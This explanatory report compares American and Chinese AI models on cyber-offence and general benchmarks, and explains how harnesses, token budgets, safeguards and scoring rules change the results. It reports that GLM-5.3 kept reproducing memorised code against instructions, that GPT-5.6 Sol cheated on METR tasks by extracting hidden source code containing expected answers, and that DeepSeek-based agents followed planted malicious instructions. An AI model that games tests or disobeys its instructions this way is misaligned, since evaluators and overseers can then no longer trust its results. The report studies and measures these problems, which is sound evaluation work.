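Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that each required a long chain of steps. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten. The two sets of scenarios weren't identical, so the scores can't give an exact gap, but the choice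 of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Safeguards can't explain it either, because GLM-5.3 refused nothing and any refusals by Astra would have made the American lead look smaller.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes relied on code it remembered from training. In a test that asked it to find flaws deliberately added to open-source software, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. This code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. CyberGym may have this problem too, since it uses public software and flaws disclosed no later than April 2025. Z.ai blocked internet access, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

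In other tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. An evaluator who checked only the final answers would have counted those runs as successes.

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to Reuters. That estimate fits the near-tie with Mythos Preview, which was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In June, CAISI had found a cyber lag of a little over four months for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's models and American models had both improved greatly in two months, by about the same amount.

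### Why did earlier reports say that China had matched Mythos?

Before GLM-5.3, people had compared another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with Mythos. In June 2026, SecureWorld's *Alert* said GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding", citing tests by the software security company Semgrep and reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Semgrep and another security company, Graphistry, had found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities.

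Government tests gave different results. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also trailed on a set of hacking challenges, 39% to 66%. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier, with the longer lag on simulated multi-step attacks.

Both sets of results can be right, because the companies tested whether a model could find flaws and CAISI tested mainly whether it could exploit them. Treating a tie at finding flaws as a tie with Mythos was a mistake, because Mythos's unusual strength was in exploiting them. Anthropic found that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture Mythos Preview's abilities when it came out, so anyone who compared it with a rival on the existing tests risked finding a tie.

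Safeguards may also have contributed. A private company that uses the public version of an American model gets its filters too. If those filters blocked some of the tasks, the American models would have scored below their real ability, while GLM-5.2's score would have been affected little or not at all.

The Chinese cybersecurity company 360 made a bolder claim that month, saying that Tulongfeng, its system for finding vulnerabilities, was as capable as Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that nobody had independently verified this. Tulongfeng combines AI models with security data and automated tools, so even a verified tie would have been between a complete security product and a general-purpose model, and much of Tulongfeng's performance might have come from the tools. It is also unclear how 360 could have made the comparison, since Anthropic allowed only vetted organisations to use Mythos.

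### Should safeguards be on or off in a fair comparison?

Evaluators should turn the safeguards off for both countries' models to find out which country can build the more capable one, and test the models as released to find out what people can get from each country. In cybersecurity, these two questions had opposite answers in late August 2026, at least for the best models from Anthropic and Z.ai.

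With safeguards off, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. But the public could download GLM-5.3 and couldn't use Mythos 5. Anthropic's public model was Fable 5, which performs like Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and CAISI measured Opus 4.8 at 38.1% with its filters off. On these figures, the public could get much stronger exploit-development ability from Z.ai than from Anthropic.

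The first comparison is the better guide to research progress and to what a government or a company's own staff might do with a model. The second is more useful for predicting what criminals or small security teams will be able to do. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack by an OpenAI agent. A more powerful American model would have helped only if Hugging Face had access to it and the model's safeguards allowed the work.

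"The public" is also too broad a term when only some users can get a product. A vetted defender could use Mythos 5, so the American lead was real for that organisation. Z.ai planned its own "trusted access" programme for GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems can control use of the model on Z.ai's own service, but, as critics told Reuters, safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

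Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score about equally where the filters don't intervene, so the two should get similar results on tests of ordinary programming or mathematics. Science tests need more care, as Vals AI's GPQA-Diamond results show.

A score with safeguards on can also become outdated even if nobody changes the model. Anthropic can make its filters stricter or looser at any time, and it withdrew Fable 5 for a period. If it relaxed the filters, Fable 5's score would rise and the gap between what the two countries offer the public would change, even though neither country's laboratories could build anything new. A published result therefore needs to state the date of the test, the safeguards in force and the share of tasks that the model refused or passed to a fallback.

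## How much do tools, computing budgets and scoring rules change a comparison?

Tools, computing budgets and scoring rules can change one model's score by more than the gap usually measured between American and Chinese models. In September 2026, an OpenAI model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test on the same day. But a change in conditions alters a national comparison only if it helps one side more than the other. When UK AISI gave models 20 times as many tokens on its cyber tasks, their scores rose a great deal, but the lag between open-weight and closed models stayed the same.

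### How did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9%?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and goal by playing. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's results in two harnesses.

In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning, and a summary replaces the older parts of a long conversation (compaction). The table gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

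| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

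The two best scores differ by 37 points. CAISI found a 33-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series.

Raising effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one in the other. More effort didn't always help, since Astra did better with none than with a little. It didn't always cost more either, probably because a model that works out how to play a game finishes it in fewer turns.

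OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July why the harness affected scores so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra were consistent with it.

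Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, so this is the figure to use in comparisons. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. Astra led Sol by 55 points in the Standard harness, not 92. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a Chinese model's Standard score would exaggerate the American lead in the same way.

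### How much does a larger budget help?

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and an agent working on a long task can use millions of them. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute caps its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on company networks, and thinks models would probably do better with even more.

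On the narrow tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. If going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens adds 4 points, the next 4 points take another 5 million tokens, and the 4 after that take another 10 million.

Time horizons make it easier to compare the effect of a larger token budget with a national lag. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given reliability. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The institute had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold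 increase would take about 13 months.

The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the 5.7 months by which Lyptus estimated that open models lag closed ones.

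A sound estimate of the lag gives both sides the same budget, so these figures don't mean that the lag itself is uncertain by ten or 13 months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* allowed 2.5 million tokens per task on its narrow tasks, and matched GLM-5.2 with American models that were four months older and DeepSeek V4 Pro with one that was five months older. With 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American models. This evidence covers only one type of test and two Chinese models, but it suggests that the worst errors come from comparing scores obtained with different budgets.

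### Why can a fixed budget favour one model?

A fixed budget favours a model that does well quickly over one that makes better use of extra time. In the invented example below, model A gains 3 points each time the budget doubles and model B gains 6.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 40% | 36% |
| 5 million | 43% | 42% |
| 10 million | 46% | 48% |
| 40 million | 52% | 60% |

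A test capped at 2.5 million tokens would put A ahead by 4 points, and one capped at 40 million would put B ahead by 8.

A token cap also cuts off the longest tasks first. In UK AISI's data, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. About 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when the budget passed 10 million tokens. Under a tight cap, a model whose main advantage is on long tasks will therefore look weaker than it is.

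The leading American models probably lose more from a tight cap on tokens than their Chinese rivals do. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that models trained with more computing power gain more per token on hard, long tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones. American companies have more computing power, so their best models' lead may grow with the token budget. Neither source tested this by comparing American and Chinese models.

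The size of the effect also varies greatly between benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models with far larger token budgets than evaluators normally use. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, but the test used only 12 problems and results differed widely between models. Scores also rose by about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test.

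On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget from 16 million tokens added just 0.3 points. But published budgets for that test range from about half a million to 16 million tokens, so two developers' scores may still reflect very different budgets.

Evaluators can even measure computing budgets in different units. McFadyen and colleagues count every token a model reads or writes, while CAISI uses a weighted total that adds together all output tokens, 23% of new input tokens and 2% of all input tokens, including repeats. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 1 million new ones, but reads 30 million in total because it rereads the conversation at every step. It has used 930,000 weighted tokens, just within CAISI's cap of 1 million for hacking challenges. By McFadyen and colleagues' count, it has used about 30 million, 12 times UK AISI's usual cap.

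### What if models get several attempts?

Allowing several attempts raises every model's score, but it can widen a gap or nearly erase it. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose two models solve hard tasks 20% and 10% of the time. If each gets three independent attempts and needs only one success, their scores rise to 49% and 27%, and the 10-point gap grows to 22 points. On easy tasks that they solve 80% and 70% of the time, three attempts raise the scores to 99% and 97%, and the gap shrinks to 2 points.

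Scores also depend on whether models get feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers within one attempt and gave credit if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 9 points when the models didn't know whether they had been right and 25 when they did. Giving credit for any correct answer also hides cases where a model replaces a good answer with a worse one, which is the one a user would receive. This happened often on HealthBench.

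### Do cheaper models do better at equal cost?

The same token budget can cost far more with one model than with another. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token network attack test at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, so one attempt with the American model cost as much as about 45 with the Chinese one.

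Those extra attempts could help a lot. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 independent attempts. But extra attempts don't help on a task the model can never do, and they are hard to use when the user can't tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker can see whether an attack worked, but someone who asks for 45 versions of a legal opinion still has to work out which one is right.

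A low-priced model can still do worse than a more expensive one when both spend the same amount. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them at $1.16 per solved challenge. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4% with its full budget of $2.10 and would have solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80. The Chinese model therefore trailed by about 8 or 18 percentage points, depending on its spending limit.

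China's price advantage also depends on the American model chosen for comparison, and is much smaller against cheap models than against the most expensive ones. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

### How should evaluators count cheating?

METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons, got very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted cheating (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the task's rules. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

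| How METR counted cheating | Task length Sol completes half the time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under the standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. If cheating had counted as success, Sol would have been far ahead of both. UK AISI estimates from METR's data that time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, the difference between Sol's 11.3 hours under the standard rule and 270 hours with cheating counted equals about a year and a half of progress, two or three times most estimates of China's lag.

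No rule for scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill. Leaving it out avoids both errors but removes evidence, and in Sol's case it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, it thinks Sol's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models, which counts against the 270-hour figure.

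Suppose two models each solve 40% of tasks honestly, and one of them also gets correct results on another 20% by cheating. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the models tie. If it counts cheating as success, the cheating model leads by 20 percentage points. If it excludes those tasks from the cheating model's results, that model scores 50% and leads by 10 points. A national comparison would have the same problem if one country's models cheated more. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so even the cheating rate depends partly on the evaluator.

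### Can a faulty installation make a model look weak?

A model can score badly because someone has installed it badly, as Epoch AI found when it ran open-weight models through hosting companies. Moonshot AI found that its Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and published a tool to check them, described in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. One cause of such differences is quantization, which stores each model parameter in fewer bits. This saves memory but can make the model less accurate. The software developer Simon Willison points out that most laboratories leave quantization to others.

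Tool use can also skew a comparison, because a model has to request tools in exactly the format it learned in training. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, traced failures in Kimi K2's tool requests to its chat template, the rules that turn a conversation into the text the model reads. The remedy was to correct the template, with no further training.

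CAISI took several precautions when it tested GLM-5.2. It ran the model on its own rented servers with the settings Z.ai recommended, and used a compressed 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. It also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics contest. The results matched Z.ai's, and a serious fault in the setup would probably have lowered them.

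For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran a weaker check, repeating only GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recommends long mathematics problems because they reveal faults that short tests miss, and it tests tool requests separately. GPQA-Diamond can't show that tools work properly, and two of V4 Pro's three largest deficits were on tests that require tools. However, faulty tool requests are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because V4 Pro also trailed by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, which don't need tools.

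A correctly installed model can still underperform if the prompt doesn't suit it. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt, which asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 was within 1.4 points of GPT-5.5 on all three tests, so most of any gap measured without it could have come from the missing prompt.

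### Should models compete under identical conditions or at their best?

When CAISI tests models as agents, it uses the same harness and the same weighted token budgets for both countries. If one model then does better, the reason can't be better software around it or a larger budget for the test.

The same test conditions can still suit one model better than another. A harness that discards private reasoning particularly handicaps a model trained to rely on that reasoning. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

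The language of the questions can also affect a comparison. CAISI's mathematics problems come from American contests, for example, and a ranking based on English questions may not hold for work in Chinese. Translating the same questions would show how much language matters. Questions written for Chinese users would also test different knowledge, such as Chinese law, so a change in the ranking would be harder to attribute to language. Language probably matters less for hacking and programming, where much of the work is in code.

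A comparison can give each model the tools and settings that suit it best. This measures what a skilled user could get from the model, including the benefit of the developer's work on the harness. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated attacks, ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and models from Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI in their own companies' harnesses. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 in Claude Code because they had no harness of their own. Every system had the same limits on steps and time, but the models running in their own developers' harnesses had an advantage over those two.

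The best-effort approach has no natural stopping point, because another week of work on prompts or tools might raise a score again. It also favours models whose developers help with the test. For a fair comparison, evaluators would need to put similar effort into each country's models and publish what they tried.

A report should give both results. Suppose country B's model trails country A's by 20 points in a shared harness but by only 5 when each uses its own. B's developers have made up for a weaker model with better software, and their customers can get nearly the same results as A's. A reader who saw only the 20-point gap would underestimate B's products, while the 5-point gap alone would make B's model look stronger than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing at matched budgets and showing how scores change as the budget grows, which would also show whether the 20-point gap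 depended on where the evaluator stopped the test.

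## What have independent evaluators found when they ran the models themselves?

Government evaluators published six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, and in all six the Chinese models were behind the best American ones. Where the evaluators estimated a lag, it was mostly between four and eight months. In one of the six, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored far below its American rivals but still passed a dangerous threshold by taking over a simulated company network from start to finish in one of ten attempts.

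### What did CAISI find in 2025?

CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reported the results in September 2025. Some of the benchmarks were private tests it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

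CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, but only performance is a matter of capability in the sense used here. For example, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker, which makes the model riskier to use but doesn't affect its ability in areas such as mathematics.

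In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had released on the 6th of that month. It published these scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
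| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, multilingual) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

K2 Thinking showed the same pattern that CAISI found five months later with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was close to the best American models in knowledge and science, and it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest by less than one problem out of 58. On Cybench, it trailed GPT-5 by more than 33 points and also scored below gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

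The scores imply a minimum lag in hacking and software, though CAISI didn't convert them into months. K2 Thinking scored lower on both hacking tests and the software test than Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025. American models had therefore reached K2 Thinking's level in those fields at least five and a half months before its release. The scores imply no minimum lag in mathematics, where K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 by 11 and 18 points.

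CAISI described K2 Thinking more harshly than its own results justified, calling it only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That description fits Cybench, on which the two models tied, but K2 Thinking gained almost 14 points on CVE-Bench and about 7 on each mathematics test. Its smallest gains were in software and general knowledge.

### How did GLM-5.2 compare with its developer's claims?

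CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and, according to its summary, published it on 17 July. The model matched GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, which puts it about six months behind overall and a little over four months behind in cybersecurity.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but on its private PortBench benchmark it found the model significantly weaker than Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview.

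Z.ai may still have described its own results accurately. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, and by 19 on PortBench. A developer who tested mostly on public coding tasks would have seen a smaller gap than CAISI did.

In the July results, GLM-5.2 scored within about 2 points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on all seven non-cyber benchmarks. CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in May. GLM-5.2 did better on hacking challenges, scoring 39% to DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated 32%. The shorter overall lag in July therefore probably reflects better hacking and a changed set of tests more than any general advance by Chinese developers between April and June.

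### How far behind were open-weight models in hacking?

In July 2026, UK AISI published a study of how long open-weight models take to reach the hacking ability of the best closed ones. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

The first part gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which puts it four months behind, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which puts it five months behind.

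UK AISI sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty, and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the February models at every level. This suggests that its good results were not limited to easy tasks. A gap would matter most on expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience, but the evidence is weakest there because only eight of the 70 tasks were at that level.

The second part used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

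V4 Pro did worse on this attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier in cyber even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag here was therefore at least seven months and possibly much longer. UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4 Pro's lag on long attacks.

UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it fails to follow a plan through hundreds of actions. These problems could require quite different training to fix, so the length of the lag on this test gives little idea of how soon a developer might catch up.

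Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models. The fall to between four and seven months is some of the best evidence that the gap in hacking narrowed, since the same institute made both measurements. But outsiders can't check the earlier measurement in detail because the institute published only the range.

The institute warned that the study covers only cyber abilities and supports no conclusions about others. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2's overall lag was about two months longer than its cyber lag, so applying the four-month figure to AI in general would have made China look closer than it was.

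The lag between open-weight models and the frontier could also grow. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2, released two months later, matched only the models from before the jump. If open-weight developers took ten months to make the same jump, the lag would grow from four months to ten, even if their models kept improving in the meantime.

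### How was Kimi K3 both behind and past a threshold?

A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. They tested the American models with filters off. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited the evaluators to a few tests.

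One of them was ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

The difference between 0 and 20 is more informative than K3's score of 32%, because a model can earn partial credit for early steps such as crashing the browser. An attacker who can only crash a browser can do far less harm than one who can control the computer. Chance can't explain the difference. If K3 could achieve code execution on as many as 7% of such tasks, it would have about a 5% chance of failing all 41.

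On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about 15.

Four closed models available to the public had already completed the attack, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3 was clearly less reliable. Ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely, because a model that succeeds once in ten tries could have a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

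A low success rate may be enough for an attacker. If K3's true rate is one in ten, someone who runs it against ten similar networks has about a 65% chance of taking over at least one. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

Real networks would often be harder to attack. The simulated one had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so failed attempts had no consequences. In a real company, the first failed attempt might lead the security team to fix the vulnerability. The simulation's designers had also built in a route to the final target.

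Readers with different purposes can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from this assessment. A researcher comparing the two countries' progress would conclude that Moonshot was well behind. The owner of a small company with an outdated network would care more that Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3 within days, and that a better American model available to vetted partners wouldn't make K3 less dangerous.

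### What have evaluators found since August 2026?

NIST's estimate for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in mid-August, was a cyber lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, but that the best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

Part of the difference may come from the date used to measure the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page dates the finding to 16 October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Counting back six to seven months from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, which would put GLM-5.3 about level with models from early spring and agree fairly well with NIST. Counting back from the announcement gives mid-January to mid-February, which would put it about level with Opus 4.6 and imply a real disagreement with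 NIST.

Tom's Hardware later described Epoch's result as a six-to-seven-month gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. But Epoch's finding was about hacking, and UK AISI had warned against drawing conclusions about AI in general from such a finding. The gap also can't be the time between the two models' releases, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 more than a month after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

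Epoch AI's later work on GLM-5.3 is better evidence of whether the model has reached a capability threshold than of how far it lags behind other models. In tests reported on 29 October, Epoch's researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A published fix shows where the flaw is, so an attacker who works quickly can exploit it before the update arrives. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce.

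This was a large change from July, when Kimi K3 failed to achieve code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The two tests are similar in that both give the model the fix for each flaw, but they use different browsers and budgets, so the results don't measure exactly how much Chinese models improved. Still, within about a month of K3's release, a different Chinese company had announced an open-weight model that could build complete browser attacks.

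Evidence on newer models is thinner. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 18-point deficit in November was on the Artificial Analysis index, which covers far more than hacking. Alibaba's Qwen 4 is a closed model, so nobody outside Alibaba can run it on their own servers to rule out hosting faults, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If more Chinese developers stop publishing their weights, independent estimates of the gap will become less certain.

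### Is the lag getting shorter?

The table below lists the lags by the release date of the model tested. The first row covers open-weight models from any country, and the figure for Kimi K2 Thinking is the minimum implied by CAISI's scores.

| Model and release date | What was tested | Evaluator | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January–September 2025 | Cyber | UK AISI | 6 to 10 |
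| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Hacking and software | CAISI | At least 5½ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | CAISI | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | UK AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Long simulated attack | UK AISI | At least 7 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | CAISI | A little over 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | UK AISI | 4 |
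| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long simulated attack | UK AISI | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber | NIST | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber | Barry | 6 to 7 |

In cyber, the lag probably shrank between 2025 and the middle of 2026. UK AISI's estimates fell, and CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to the same model as UK AISI did, using different tasks. The trend after that is unclear because evaluators disagree about GLM-5.3. NIST estimates that the lag stayed at about four months, which would mean Chinese developers repeated much of the April jump about as quickly as they had matched earlier American progress. Epoch estimates a longer lag, which would mean either that Chinese developers fell further behind or that Epoch's index is stricter than the government tests.

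The two overall figures aren't enough for a trend, because the tests changed between them.

Epoch AI's general index doesn't show the gap narrowing either. On that index, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months in an earlier study and, on a generous test, by four months since January 2026. The general lag therefore seems to have stayed flat or risen slightly while UK AISI saw the cyber lag fall.

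The measured lag depends about as much on the type of task as on the date. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attack. That difference is about as large as the total improvement UK AISI has reported since 2025. An evaluator who switched from long attacks to narrow tasks would appear to find rapid progress even if the lag had not changed.

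Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, summarises the last year of evaluations by saying that China is "always months behind". The table supports that, but not a confident claim that the gap is growing or shrinking.

### Can an American agency judge Chinese models fairly?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department of the United States, one of the two rivals, and its tasks include comparing the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

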